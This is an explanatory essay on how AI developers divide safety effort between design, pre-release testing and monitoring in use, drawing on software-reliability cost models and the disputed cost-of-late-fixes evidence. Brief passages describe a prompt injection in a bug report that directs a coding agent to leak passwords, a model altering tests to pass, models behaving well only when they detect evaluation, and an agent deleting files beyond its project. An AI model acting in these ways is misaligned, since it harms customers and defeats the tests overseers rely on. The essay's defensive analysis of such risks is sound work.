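# Dividing AI safety effort between design, evaluation before release and monitoring in use

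## Three stages of safety work and how effort is now divided

Safety assurance means finding and reducing the dangers in a system and giving people reason to believe it is safe enough. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do this at three broad stages. While they design a system, they can work out how it might cause harm and build in barriers. Once they have trained a model, they can test it before release. After release, they can monitor it in use and respond to problems. All three stages draw on the same engineers, computing power and time, so a developer that puts more into one has less for the others.

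Makers of ordinary software have faced this choice for decades, and a good deal of the evidence comes from them, but not all of it applies to AI. A programmer can find the mistake in a faulty program by reading it line by line. An AI model's behaviour comes from training rather than from lines someone wrote, so the developer has to discover much of it afterwards.

### A coding agent from design to use

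A company building a coding agent might give a language model tools to read a customer's code, edit files, run commands and submit changes. In the design stage, the team decides what the agent may do, including whether it can reach the internet, read stored passwords, or merge its changes without a person's approval. Part of this stage is threat modelling, which means working out who or what could cause harm through the system, by what route, and what would block it. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a public bug report that the agent will read, telling it to send the customer's passwords to an outside server. Denying the agent free access to the internet blocks that route, whichever model it uses. At this stage the team can examine the whole plan, including routes that no attacker may try for years, but it has no model to observe and can only guess how the agent will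 behave.

Design is also the time to decide what will count as a failure. The position paper *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) discusses the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American criminal courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score carries the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. The two sides could both be right about the same data, so more observation of the tool would not have ended the argument, because nobody had set the standard beforehand.

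During training, staff can inspect the data and the rewards that shape the model. For example, a coding model may learn to pass a test by altering the test. Staff who examine the reward can find the incentive to do this, while people who see only the finished model have to infer the cause from its behaviour.

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing the trained model, or the finished agent, for dangerous abilities and behaviour before release. The company's testers can give the agent a dummy copy of a customer's database and a password it should not use, run the task five hundred times, and count how often it misbehaves. They can also create situations that would be disastrous in real use, but they cannot reproduce the behaviour of real customers. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that a modern AI system rarely consists of a single model. It sits among data sources, other software and people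 who change their habits in response to it, so a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) gives a narrow view. Some models also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, so their good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

The company may next have its own engineers use the agent before releasing it to the public. This internal deployment provides real tasks, sessions that run for hours, and complete logs. The users are few, skilled and mostly well-meaning, so they reveal little about misuse. They also give the agent access to the company's own code and servers, which is one reason some argue that risk begins before release.

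At release, the company chooses who gets the agent and in what form, and that choice determines how much it can observe later. If it runs the agent on its own servers, it can log sessions and withdraw the product quickly. If it sells access to the model alone, other firms build their own agents on it, and Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that these agents may lack many of the safeguards in the company's own app. If it publishes an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it cannot monitor all use or recall the copies.

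Post-deployment monitoring means watching a system in use to detect and respond to failures and misuse. It covers real customers, real attackers and very large numbers of sessions, none of which a laboratory has. If a failure occurs once in a million sessions, a thousand test runs have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it, but ten million sessions a month will produce it about ten times, harming a customer each time. The company will learn of these failures only if someone or something is looking for them.

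### What it means for effort to pay off

The value of doing more work at a stage depends on how much harm the next unit of effort, such as an extra week of an engineer's time, would prevent. Economists call this the marginal return, and it can differ sharply from the average return on all the effort so far. The first week of threat modelling on the coding agent will probably turn up the planted bug report, but the twentieth may turn up nothing, even if the twenty weeks together were very valuable.

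Three quantities determine the marginal return at any stage: how far the extra effort raises the chance of finding a danger, what the fix costs at that point, and how much harm occurs before the fix is in place. Write Δp for the rise in the chance, *c* for the cost of the fix and *H* for the harm. Let *c*₀ and *H*₀ stand for the cost and the harm if the company learns of the danger only when an outsider complains. With cost and harm in the same unit, the extra effort is worth

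Δp × [(*H*₀ + *c*₀) − (*H* + *c*)]

for that one danger, and its total return is the sum over all the dangers it might turn up.

Suppose a fault in the coding agent, if left alone, will cost customers $1,000,000 before anyone complains, and then $50,000 to fix. An extra week of design work raises the chance of finding the fault by 2 percentage points. Fixing it then would cost $5,000 and prevent the customers' losses, so the week is worth 0.02 × $1,045,000, or $20,900. An extra week of monitoring raises the chance of catching the fault early by 10 points, but by then customers have lost $300,000 and the fix costs $50,000. That week is worth 0.10 × $700,000, or $70,000. In this example, the extra week is worth more when spent on monitoring, even though the fault is found later and costs ten times as much to fix.

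If the fault instead does nearly all its damage at the first occurrence, say $950,000 before anyone can react, the week of monitoring is worth only 0.10 × $50,000, or $5,000, even though the monitoring team is just as skilled. Design is then worth four times as much. Much of the disagreement over where to put safety effort arises because people have different kinds of fault in mind, some like this one and some like the last. The returns to each stage also depend on the other stages, since testers can't find a danger that designers have already removed, and any rule for dividing a whole budget has to allow for that.

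The word "fix" in the formula also covers three different things. Finding a danger means learning that it exists, repairing it means removing the cause, and containing it means limiting the harm while the cause remains. Suppose monitoring reveals that the agent sometimes deletes files outside the project it is working on. The company can contain this within hours by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete or by restoring an earlier version. Repair takes far longer, because it may mean finding out which rewards taught the model to delete too much, retraining it and repeating the tests. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that people who correct a deployed model have too little time for full retraining and need other ways of turning an audit finding into a change in the model.

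*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international risk management standards in separating risk identification, risk analysis, the judgement of whether risks are acceptable, and mitigation. It then divides mitigation by what the measure acts on: the training data, the model, the system around the model, or the wider world. A company has to filter training data before the model is trained on it, but it can limit the agent's permissions at almost any time while it still controls the system.

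A stage of safety work may be excellent for finding dangers but offer little chance to repair them. An evaluation that uncovers a serious fault prevents no harm if the company releases the agent anyway. The developer of an open-weight model may find a fault in use and repair it in the next version, yet have no way to contain it in copies already released. Comparing stages only by the dangers found at each is misleading when the stages differ in what people can do about the dangers they find.

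### Where the effort goes now

Few developers publish how many people or how much computing power they assign to each stage, so outsiders rely on what they can count, such as published papers. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a keyword search and then an AI model to narrow the set to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 of which had authors at the companies. An AI model then sorted each paper into one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

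Company safety research concentrated on two of the eight areas: alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and testing and evaluation. Both happen mostly before release. The team used AI models to examine the testing papers more closely, and the models classified only about 15 to 35% as dealing substantively with systems in use. Work on the risks of deployed products stayed a low priority at the companies throughout the period.

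The study found that only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters of deployment, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or false statements by models. This is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers (67 of about 1,527, after the team divided credit among co-authors), not of their safety papers, which made up only about 16% of the total. The team found the 67 by searching titles and abstracts for words like "clinician", "phishing" and "sycophancy" (a model's habit of flattering its user), so the figure measures subject matter and only loosely reflects the stage of work. For example, it includes laboratory tests for sycophancy but might miss a paper on spotting hijacked coding agents in server logs.

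Strauss and colleagues attribute the neglect largely to commercial motives and to the view that danger lies in the model itself and in remote catastrophes. Companies have reason to keep quiet about harm from their own products, but universities, which have no such products to protect, reached only 6% on the same measure. Lack of access probably explains much of the universities' low figure, because the companies hold the logs and outside researchers work from press reports and a few public collections of chats. The gap between universities and companies was much wider on particular subjects, with 53 university papers on misinformation against 8 from the companies.

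The count has a serious weakness as a guide to how companies spend their effort, because what they publish may not reflect the work they do. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderating and filtering content, a safeguard that Strauss and colleagues themselves describe as widely deployed. A company can employ a large monitoring team that publishes nothing, for fear of lawsuits or of instructing attackers, while its alignment researchers publish routinely. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, so the count misses some evaluation work. The data stop in March 2025, before much of the recent growth in agents. The study is still useful for showing that published knowledge about safety leans heavily towards the period before release.

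Design work still has gaps despite that lean. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature for the most capable general-purpose systems, whose abilities vary with the tools and instructions that users give them. They add that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Much of the published research on pre-release safety concerns models that already exist.

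### When harms arise and when to prevent them

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) places most of the risks it classifies after deployment, which at first seems a reason to move effort towards monitoring. The repository is a database of risks that other authors have described. Its March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, and the team could classify 1,480 of them by cause and timing. Of these, 62% were placed after deployment and 13% before, while the other 25% either spanned both periods or had no stated time. Governance documents show a similar pattern. For *AI Lifecycle Stages*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort a collection of these documents and found that they mention risks most often at the stages of deployment and of operation and monitoring.

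These figures count the risks people have written down, so a spelling error in a chatbot's answer and an engineered pandemic could each fill one row. Slattery and colleagues did not measure how likely or how severe the risks are, and they say that the right distribution would depend on both. If anything, they worry that attention to risks after deployment may lead people to overlook threats from development itself. They add that the timing categories simplify a process in which developers release, monitor, retrain and release again.

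Even a perfect count of harms by date would not show when they could have been prevented. Bridges collapse in use, but careful design can help prevent it. When the coding agent sends a customer's passwords to a thief, the harm happens after release, but the easiest way to prevent it was a decision about internet access that the team made before it had a model. One of the repository's categories, AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, includes behaviour that people introduce during design and development and that may do harm much later. But if criminals invent a new fraud that depends on the agent, no designer could have anticipated it, and the company's best chance is to notice it quickly. To divide its effort well, a developer needs to know when each danger became preventable and how hard it was to prevent, as well as when it did harm.

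European Union law sets duties for every stage, but they start at different times. The AI Act (European Union, 2024) regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring and AI used as a safety part in certain regulated products. Their providers must manage risks during design and show before sale that the system is accurate and robust. Article 72 also requires them to collect and analyse data on the system throughout its lifetime, under a monitoring plan included in the technical documentation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed the design and testing duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It also replaced a planned binding template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. It did not postpone Article 72. A regulatory tracker, Digital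 Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, lists the monitoring duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to high-risk systems in one group of regulated products. On that reading, their providers must monitor two years before the design and testing duties bind them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers models instead of finished products. For models that could pose risks on the largest scale, signatories undertake to identify and analyse those risks during development, to evaluate the model and report on it before putting it on the market, and afterwards to monitor it and report serious incidents.

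## Mathematical models of how to divide the effort

A developer has divided its safety budget well when the last unit of effort at every stage prevents the same amount of harm. In the first example of the faulty coding agent, an extra week of design was worth about $20,000 and an extra week of monitoring $70,000, so moving a week from design to monitoring would gain roughly $50,000 without adding to the total effort. The company should keep moving weeks until the two values are equal. They normally converge because each week added to monitoring is worth less than the one before, while each week taken from design is worth more.

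The best budget may give some kinds of work no money. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out the best spending for a company that defends an AI system against attackers. In their solution, the company funds each defence until its marginal benefit equals its marginal cost, and spends nothing on a defence if the first dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit.

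The rule can mislead when returns rise before they fall. A monitoring team may catch almost nothing until it has built the software to collect and search its logs. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) allows for an S-shaped curve, on which early effort barely raises the chance of finding a problem, later effort raises it steeply, and further effort adds little. Such work looks worthless after its first week, even if ten weeks of it would prevent more harm than ten weeks of anything else. A company therefore has to compare whole programmes of work as well as single weeks.

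To apply the rule, a developer also needs to know how quickly returns fall at each stage. Software engineers have built models of this since the early 1970s, mostly to decide how long to test a program before releasing it.

### When to stop testing

The classic answer comes from Goel and Okumoto, who, according to Huang and Lyu (2005), in *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency*, were the first to treat the release date as a matter of costs and benefits. Their model starts with a program that contains *a* defects, meaning flaws in a system or its specification that can make it behave wrongly. Testers find defects at a rate proportional to the number still there. If *m* is the expected number found after *t* weeks, and *b* is the rate at which testers find each remaining defect, then

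d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*), which gives *m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

With 100 defects and *b* = 0.1, testers find about 63 in the first ten weeks, 23 in the next ten and 9 in the ten after that.

Now let *c*₁ be the cost of fixing a defect before release, *c*₂ the higher cost of fixing it afterwards, and *c*₃ the cost of a week of testing. If users eventually run into every defect that remains, releasing after *T* weeks costs

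*C*(*T*) = *c*₁*m*(*T*) + *c*₂[*a* − *m*(*T*)] + *c*₃*T*.

After *T* weeks, *a*e^(−*bT*) defects remain. One more week finds about *b* times that number and saves *c*₂ − *c*₁ on each. Testing is worth continuing until this saving falls to the cost of the week:

*ab*e^(−*bT*)(*c*₂ − *c*₁) = *c*₃.

Solving for *T* gives the best release time:

*T** = (1/*b*) ln[*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃].

The answer depends heavily on how much more a fix costs after release. In the table, only that cost varies, while *a* = 100, *b* = 0.1, *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₃ = 2 stay fixed.

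| Cost of a fix after release (*c*₂) | Best testing time | Defects left at release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | none | 100 |
| 2 | 16 weeks | 20 |
| 10 | 38 weeks | 2.2 |
| 100 | 62 weeks | 0.2 |

When *c*₂ is 2, 20 defects remain after 16 weeks. Another week of testing would find about two of them and save one unit on each, which would barely cover the cost of that week. When *c*₂ is 100, testing stays worthwhile until the expected number of remaining defects falls to 0.2, at which point there is roughly an 80% chance that none remain.

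The number of defects left at the best release time is *c*₃/[*b*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)], which does not depend on *a*. The company should therefore test a program that starts with 200 defects for seven weeks longer than one that starts with 100, but release both with the same number of defects remaining.

A company loses far more by underestimating the cost of late fixes than by overestimating it. Suppose it believes *c*₂ is 2 and stops testing after 16 weeks, but the true figure is 100. Its total cost is then about 2,110 units, when the best plan would have cost 244. If it instead tests for 62 weeks when *c*₂ is only 2, it spends 224 units instead of 152. In this example, at least, a developer unsure of the ratio should lean towards more testing. Huang and Lyu, relying on work by Boehm, put *c*₂ at about ten times *c*₁. A developer can check that figure against project records.

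Commercial pressure affects the model through the weekly cost, *c*₃, which can include what the company loses by releasing late, as Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) note in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*. If delay raises *c*₃ from 2 to 20 in the last row of the table, the best testing time drops from 62 weeks to 39, and the company releases with two defects instead of 0.2. If the cost of delay is high enough, it is best to skip testing. The harm may fall on customers while the cost of delay falls on the company, so the best testing time also depends on whose costs *c*₂ includes.

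Some of the reliability model's assumptions fit AI badly. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the model assumes that every defect has the same constant chance of discovery and that repair is immediate and perfect. Correcting a line of code can come close to such a repair, but retraining an AI model may not. Majumdar and Chavan point out that further training can weaken protections the AI model already had. The assumption about discovery also fails when an AI model recognises tests and behaves well in them, because the chance of finding its bad behaviour may be close to zero however long testing lasts.

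Even for ordinary software, the formula has seldom been tried in practice. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, write that most release formulas of this kind are "either unused or untested". They tried this one on a record of 397 defects from a real project, with assumed costs of $100 for a fix before release, $15,000 for one after, and $20 per unit of testing time. They re-estimated *a* and *b* at regular intervals, as a manager would have to do. Releasing as soon as the calculated date had passed, at time 30,500, would have cost 21% more than the best possible choice. Waiting until 51,000 would have cost only 0.3% more. This is a single data set, and Nagaraju and Fiondella had to assume that the program contained no defects beyond the 397, but it is plausible that early data can make a program look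 closer to finished than it is.

### Methods with different blind spots

Goel and Okumoto treat testing as one activity and all defects as equally hard to find. But a defect that is easy to find by reading code may be very hard to find by running the program. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) built a model in which difficulty depends on both the defect and the method. They define difficulty as the chance that one application of the method misses the defect. A method's "difficulty function" gives this chance for every defect.

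Take two equally common types of defect. Method A misses the first type with a chance of 0.1 and the second with a chance of 0.9. Method B does the reverse. Each method used once misses half of all defects, so on average they are equally good. If repeated attempts were independent, two applications of A would miss 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. In fact they miss

½(0.1² + 0.9²) = 41%.

The first application has already found most of the defects that A can easily see. What remains is mostly the second type, which A will probably miss again. A third application brings the share missed down only to 36.5%. Applying A and then B misses

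½(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 9%.

After one round of A, then, a second round finds 9 more defects in every 100, while a first round of B finds 41.

Both results follow from simple algebra. The difficulty θ of a defect is the chance that a given method misses it. For a randomly chosen defect, the chance that two applications of the method both miss is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. A variance cannot be negative, so repeating a method never does better than if the misses were independent, and it does worse whenever some defects are harder for that method than others. For two different methods, the chance that both miss is the product of their average difficulties plus the covariance, which measures whether the same defects are hard for both. If the defects that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the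 pair does better than independent misses would give. The same algebra holds if each defect is weighted by how often it makes the program fail.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters trained computer science students either to check a program by reading it or to test it by running it. The results cover 27 checkers and 36 testers, who each worked on two simulated signalling programs. Each program contained eight planted defects, copied from defects that researchers had seen at signalling contractors.

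Testers and checkers tended to miss very different defects. Testers missed one defect 94% of the time, while checkers missed it 15% of the time. For another defect, the figures were 19% for testers and 78% for checkers. Across both programs, one round of checking missed 42.6% of defects and one round of testing missed 48.3%. From these results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two rounds of checking would miss 24.4%, two rounds of testing 30.6%, and one of each 18.9%. The mixed pair did best even though checking was the better method on its own. No student did both jobs, so the figures for pairs assume that, for any given defect, one person's miss does not affect another's.

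Littlewood and colleagues show that when methods are equally good, both singly and in repeated use, a team should spread its effort over them as evenly as possible. With five rounds of work and three such methods, a split of two, two and one beats three, one and one. When the methods are not equally good, the best mix depends on which defects the program contains. In the railway experiment, testers were much better than checkers at finding defects involving the labels for train routes. These made up a quarter of the planted defects. Littlewood and colleagues estimate that if they made up half, testing twice would miss 19.2% of the defects and mixing the methods would miss 19.4%. This small advantage for repetition is doubtful because the estimate treats all the defects in a class as equally hard to find, which makes repeating one method look more effective than it is.

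Applied to AI, the model supports keeping some effort at each stage, provided that the stages have different blind spots. Threat modelling can reveal that a planted bug report might hijack the coding agent, but it will probably miss a strange habit that the agent picks up in training, which repeated test runs may expose. A company that adds a fifth set of test tasks much like the first four is applying method A again, even if it counts the new set as a separate safeguard.

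Bloomfield and Guerra, in *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, extend this reasoning to a whole project. In their model, each stage of development creates defects and also acts as a barrier that catches some of those already present. The escaped defects, which pass every check before release, are the sum over all types of

(number created) × (share missed by barrier 1) × (share missed by barrier 2) × …

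Suppose a project creates 10 defects in its specification and 100 in its code, and each type faces three barriers. If each barrier catches 20% of the specification defects that reach it and 80% of the coding defects, about five specification defects and fewer than one coding defect will get past all three. Raising one barrier's catch rate for specification defects from 20% to 40% would stop 1.3 more defects, while making one barrier perfect against coding defects would stop only 0.8 more.

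Bloomfield and Guerra found a similar imbalance at a company that makes safety-critical systems. Its barriers against requirements defects were about ten times weaker than those against design and coding defects, so they expected most of the defects that escaped into release to be requirements defects. Using rates from one of the company's projects, they predicted about four escaped defects in another, and users found five. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and they had doubts about the second project's data. When they varied the strength of all the reviews in the model, the number of escaped defects changed, but the total caught before release hardly did, because later barriers caught much of what earlier ones missed. A manager who judges safety work by the number of problems it finds could therefore weaken a barrier without noticing.

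Wagner's model combines the difficulty of finding defects with costs, including the cost of repair after release and of the damage a failure does. To see which quantities matter most, Wagner simulated a small program with 10 to 15 defects and seven ways of finding them, from inspecting requirements to testing the finished system. The kind of document in which a defect began, such as the requirements or the code, accounted on its own for 47% of the variation in the return on investment, compared with 12% for the amount of effort, 7% for the average difficulty of detection and 5% for the cost of repair after release. The first figure may be so high partly because Wagner did not know where defects usually begin and so treated every kind of document as equally likely. For lack of data, Wagner also left out the cost of damage, which could outweigh everything else in the calculation for a dangerous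 AI system.

### Preventing failures or containing them

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put damage at the centre. They divide the expected loss from each decision an AI system makes into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm given failure) × severity.

Better training and testing reduce the chance that a system fails. Human approval, off switches and monitoring reduce the chance that a failure causes harm, since they can stop a bad output before anyone acts on it. In one illustration, a bank uses AI to judge 1,000 loan applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If the bank automates almost everything, 85% of failures cause harm and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If people review most approvals, 15% cause harm and the expected loss falls to $225,000.

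Srivastava and Sah conclude that for highly automated systems, where most failures cause harm, money should shift from validating the model towards controlling its deployment. Their equation does not support this. It multiplies the failure rate by the chance that a failure causes harm, so the value of reducing one depends on the level of the other. In the automated bank, cutting the failure rate by one percentage point saves 0.01 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $425 per application. In the bank with human review, it saves only $75. Cutting the chance of harm given failure by one point saves 0.01 × 0.03 × $50,000, or $15, in both banks. A high chance of harm given failure therefore makes preventing failures more valuable but does not change the value of reducing that chance by one point.

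Percentage points can mislead here, because moving from 85% to 84% may be much easier than moving from 3% to 2%. A fairer comparison is the proportion by which the next dollar reduces each factor. Suppose each $100,000 spent on testing always cuts the failure rate by 20%, and each $100,000 spent on oversight always cuts the chance of harm given failure by 30%. Economists would call these exponential returns. The expected loss falls by the same percentages, so oversight is the better purchase whether the bank's expected loss starts at $1,275,000 or $225,000. If returns stayed exponential at every level of spending, the bank should put its whole budget into oversight. In reality the percentages shrink as a company uses up its cheapest measures, and it should divide its money so that the last dollar on each side gives the same proportional reduction.

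Srivastava and Sah could still be right about where the money should go. A company that automated a process in a hurry may have skipped cheap controls that would remove a large share of the harm, while its testing team has already done the easy work. Checking this would require data from real systems on what the next measure would cost and achieve. The figures for the bank are invented for illustration, and Srivastava and Sah leave empirical testing to later work.

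Their one real case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012 it installed new software that accidentally reactivated old code, and in 45 minutes it lost $440 million. Srivastava and Sah assume that the most it could have lost was $500 million and that a failure had a 0.9 chance of causing harm. They then solve for the chance of failure:

$440 million ÷ (0.9 × $500 million) ≈ 0.98.

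This calculation treats a single loss as the average over many installations, but the firm could have lost $440 million that day even if the true chance of failure was 1%. The result also depends on the assumed maximum. With a maximum of $1 billion, the chance of failure would be 0.49, and with $450 million it would be above 1, which is impossible.

Srivastava and Sah then compare two remedies. They assume stronger oversight would lower the chance of harm given failure to 0.15, which reduces the expected loss to $74 million, 83% below the actual loss. They assume better testing would lower the chance of failure to 0.1, which reduces the expected loss to $45 million, 90% below the actual loss. Testing does better on these numbers, but both results follow directly from the assumed improvements. They also estimate that containment would be worth $490 million if it removed the whole chance of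 harm given failure. The same arithmetic gives $450 million for removing the whole chance of failure, so the choice depends almost entirely on which chance is cheaper to reduce.

The case also shows that monitoring fits awkwardly into the formula. One proposed remedy is an off switch that halts trading within five minutes. It would not have prevented harm, but it would have limited the losses to about $49 million if they built up steadily. That benefit belongs in the severity factor, which Srivastava and Sah treat as fixed by the kind of work the system does. Much of monitoring's value comes from shortening the detection lag, the time between a failure's first occurrence in use and its discovery. A formula that holds severity constant omits that value or counts it in the wrong place.

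They also assume that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure, but admit that this may be false for Knight Capital, where automation may have discouraged careful testing. If so, a decision about deployment changed the amount of testing, so the two budgets were not separate.

### What the models leave out

All these models use averages, which suit losses that a company can absorb and repair. But the program with 100 defects might have 99 that cost 1 unit each after release and one that costs 9,901. The average is 100, so the release-time formula again gives 62 weeks of testing. If the worst defect is as easy to find as the others, it has a 0.2% chance of remaining undetected after that time. If it is ten times harder to find, the chance is 54%. Rare and severe failures may well be harder to find, since they need unusual conditions to appear.

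The cost *c*₂ also applies only if someone can make the repair. The developer can't repair released copies of an open-weight model, and no one can reverse a death. In Srivastava and Sah's formula, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1,000, although most companies could survive the certain loss. Knight Capital lost nearly all its capital in 45 minutes, and another firm later acquired it.

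Attackers make averages even less reliable, because they look for whatever the defender has missed. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race in which the company and an attacker search for the same flaw. The flaw does no harm if the company finds it first, but if the attacker does, the system stays compromised until the company repairs it. The attacker knows how well the company searches and repairs, and gives up if the expected gain does not cover the cost of searching. In the model, the attacker gives up once the company's rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair reaches a threshold. Fast repair can prevent attacks as well as shorten them, because it leaves a successful attacker less time to profit.

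In their basic numerical example, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling either the rate of discovery or the rate of repair lowers this to 29%. Doubling the rate of repair also halves the length of each compromise, so it prevents more harm. In another of their examples, two companies suffer compromises equally often, but the one that can invest in faster repair has an expected compromise time of 0.25 units, compared with 0.58 for the other. Counting only successful attacks would miss this difference. The parameters are illustrative, and the model assumes that harm grows with the length of the compromise. That assumption fits an attacker who quietly uses a company's servers for weeks, but not one who copies every password immediately.

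An attacker can also reword an attack that the company has blocked, so it matters how widely each repair applies. Majumdar and Chavan give a formula for testers who try one attack at random in each round. For 1,000 attacks in ten families of 100, blocking them all takes about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair stops only the attack the testers found, and about 29 rounds if it stops the whole family. Design decisions often have this broad effect. For example, the limit on the coding agent's internet access works however the attacker words the instruction.

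The models also account for little of what a company learns from one release to the next. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) describes a method that uses past experience to decide when to stop testing, and Awasthi and Chaudhary treat a defect that appears in an older version as nearly equivalent to one found in the version under development. Neither approach counts the benefit to later designs. Suppose investigating a failure of the coding agent costs $50,000 and prevents $30,000 of further harm from the current version. The investigation costs more than it saves on that version, but if the discovery also lets designers keep the flaw out of the next three versions, saving $30,000 each time, it prevents $120,000 of harm in total. Majumdar and Chavan leave repeated rounds of this kind to future research. They also note that an incident report can help prevent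 a recurrence but comes too late to prevent the first harm, so a developer can rely on this kind of learning only for failures it can tolerate happening once.

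## Project records on what late fixes cost

Software engineers have said for decades that a defect costs about 100 times as much to fix after release as during design. This is the best-known form of the delayed issue effect, the claim that a defect costs much more to fix the longer it stays in a system. In the release-time example, a company that believes the ratio is 100 tests for 62 weeks, while one that believes it is 2 stops after 16. Published estimates of the increase range from almost nothing to more than a thousandfold. They come from very different systems and do not all count the same costs.

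### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, first reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix later in a project, and he published the version of this finding that lasted in a 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*. A chart in the book shows the relative cost of fixing a defect at each stage of a project, using results from TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold between the requirements stage, when a team sets out what the system must do, and delivery. On small projects, it rises less steeply.

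Boehm (1983) explains in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* why later fixes cost more. Correcting a requirement before anyone has acted on it may mean changing one sentence. Once the team has built on it, they must also rework the design, code, documents and training materials that depend on it, and then retest the system. Boehm adds that on large projects mistakes in requirements and design outnumber mistakes in code, so most errors exist before coding begins.

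The explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check the numbers. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced citations of the effect, nearly all of them to Boehm's 1981 book or related works. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, including the four behind Boehm's chart. Those four did not publish their data points, and they variously measured cost as working time, calendar time and price.

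Later figures were higher. According to McConnell's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001), Boehm and Philip Papaccio reported in 1988 that requirements defects could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once they had reached users. The largest figures come from a NASA paper, *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004), which estimated costs for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft. If correcting a requirements error costs 1 unit during the requirements stage, the paper estimates that it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during building, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation.

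The top of that last range is more than 50 times the bottom, and one of the three methods behind the estimates used a hypothetical project. A late change to a satellite may also mean rebuilding hardware, which a web application's maker never has to do. Menzies and colleagues examined nine entries that the NASA team had listed as earlier studies. Four were invented examples, and only one, Boehm's book, used data from real projects. This removes most of the independent support for NASA's own estimates, though it does not refute them.

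Boehm himself later narrowed the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) write that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive, and say they added "often" because the ratio is nearer 5 for small, non-critical systems. They also report that good architecture, meaning how a system is divided into parts and how those parts connect, can greatly reduce the rise in cost even in large critical systems, because it confines most fixes to small, separate modules. Their example is a million-line military system on which, according to Menzies and colleagues, the cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing.

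### The missing IBM study

Many people who repeat the claim cite neither Boehm nor NASA. Hillel Wayne writes in the newsletter Computer Things that online articles about it all use the same chart and credit it to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". In *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, the programmer and consultant Laurent Bossavit compares the spread of such claims to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along until it becomes unrecognisable.

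Bossavit's online note *Rubric* traces the IBM figures to a best-selling textbook by Roger Pressman. Pressman wrote that an error costing 1 unit to correct during design would cost 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. The textbook cites 1981 course notes from an IBM institute. Bossavit found that the institute was a training programme for IBM's employees, and found no sign that it had done the research itself. If there were ever project data behind the ratios, they date from 1981 at the latest and could be as old as 1967.

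A second note by Bossavit shows how the figures changed as people copied them. In 2006 a web article by Mukesh Soni said that the IBM institute "has reported" them. The article garbled the ratios, so that a fix after release appeared to cost up to 100 times more than a fix during maintenance, even though maintenance also comes after release. Bossavit found about 130 copies of the garbled phrase on the web and nine in scholarly articles.

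One reader replied that most of the figures come from a 2002 report by the American standards agency NIST. That report may explain some recent citations, but the ratios are older, since Bossavit had already found a 1995 paper that cites them through Pressman's book.

Bossavit considers Boehm's work better sourced than the IBM chart, but doubts the evidence as a whole, which "appeared to fade into anecdote" on close inspection. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) quotes that judgement and attributes the claim's survival to confirmation bias, since people seldom question evidence for something they already believe. The belief is common. Menzies and colleagues asked practising software engineers about 11 rules, and the engineers agreed most with the rule that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in use, although only 16 people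 rated it.

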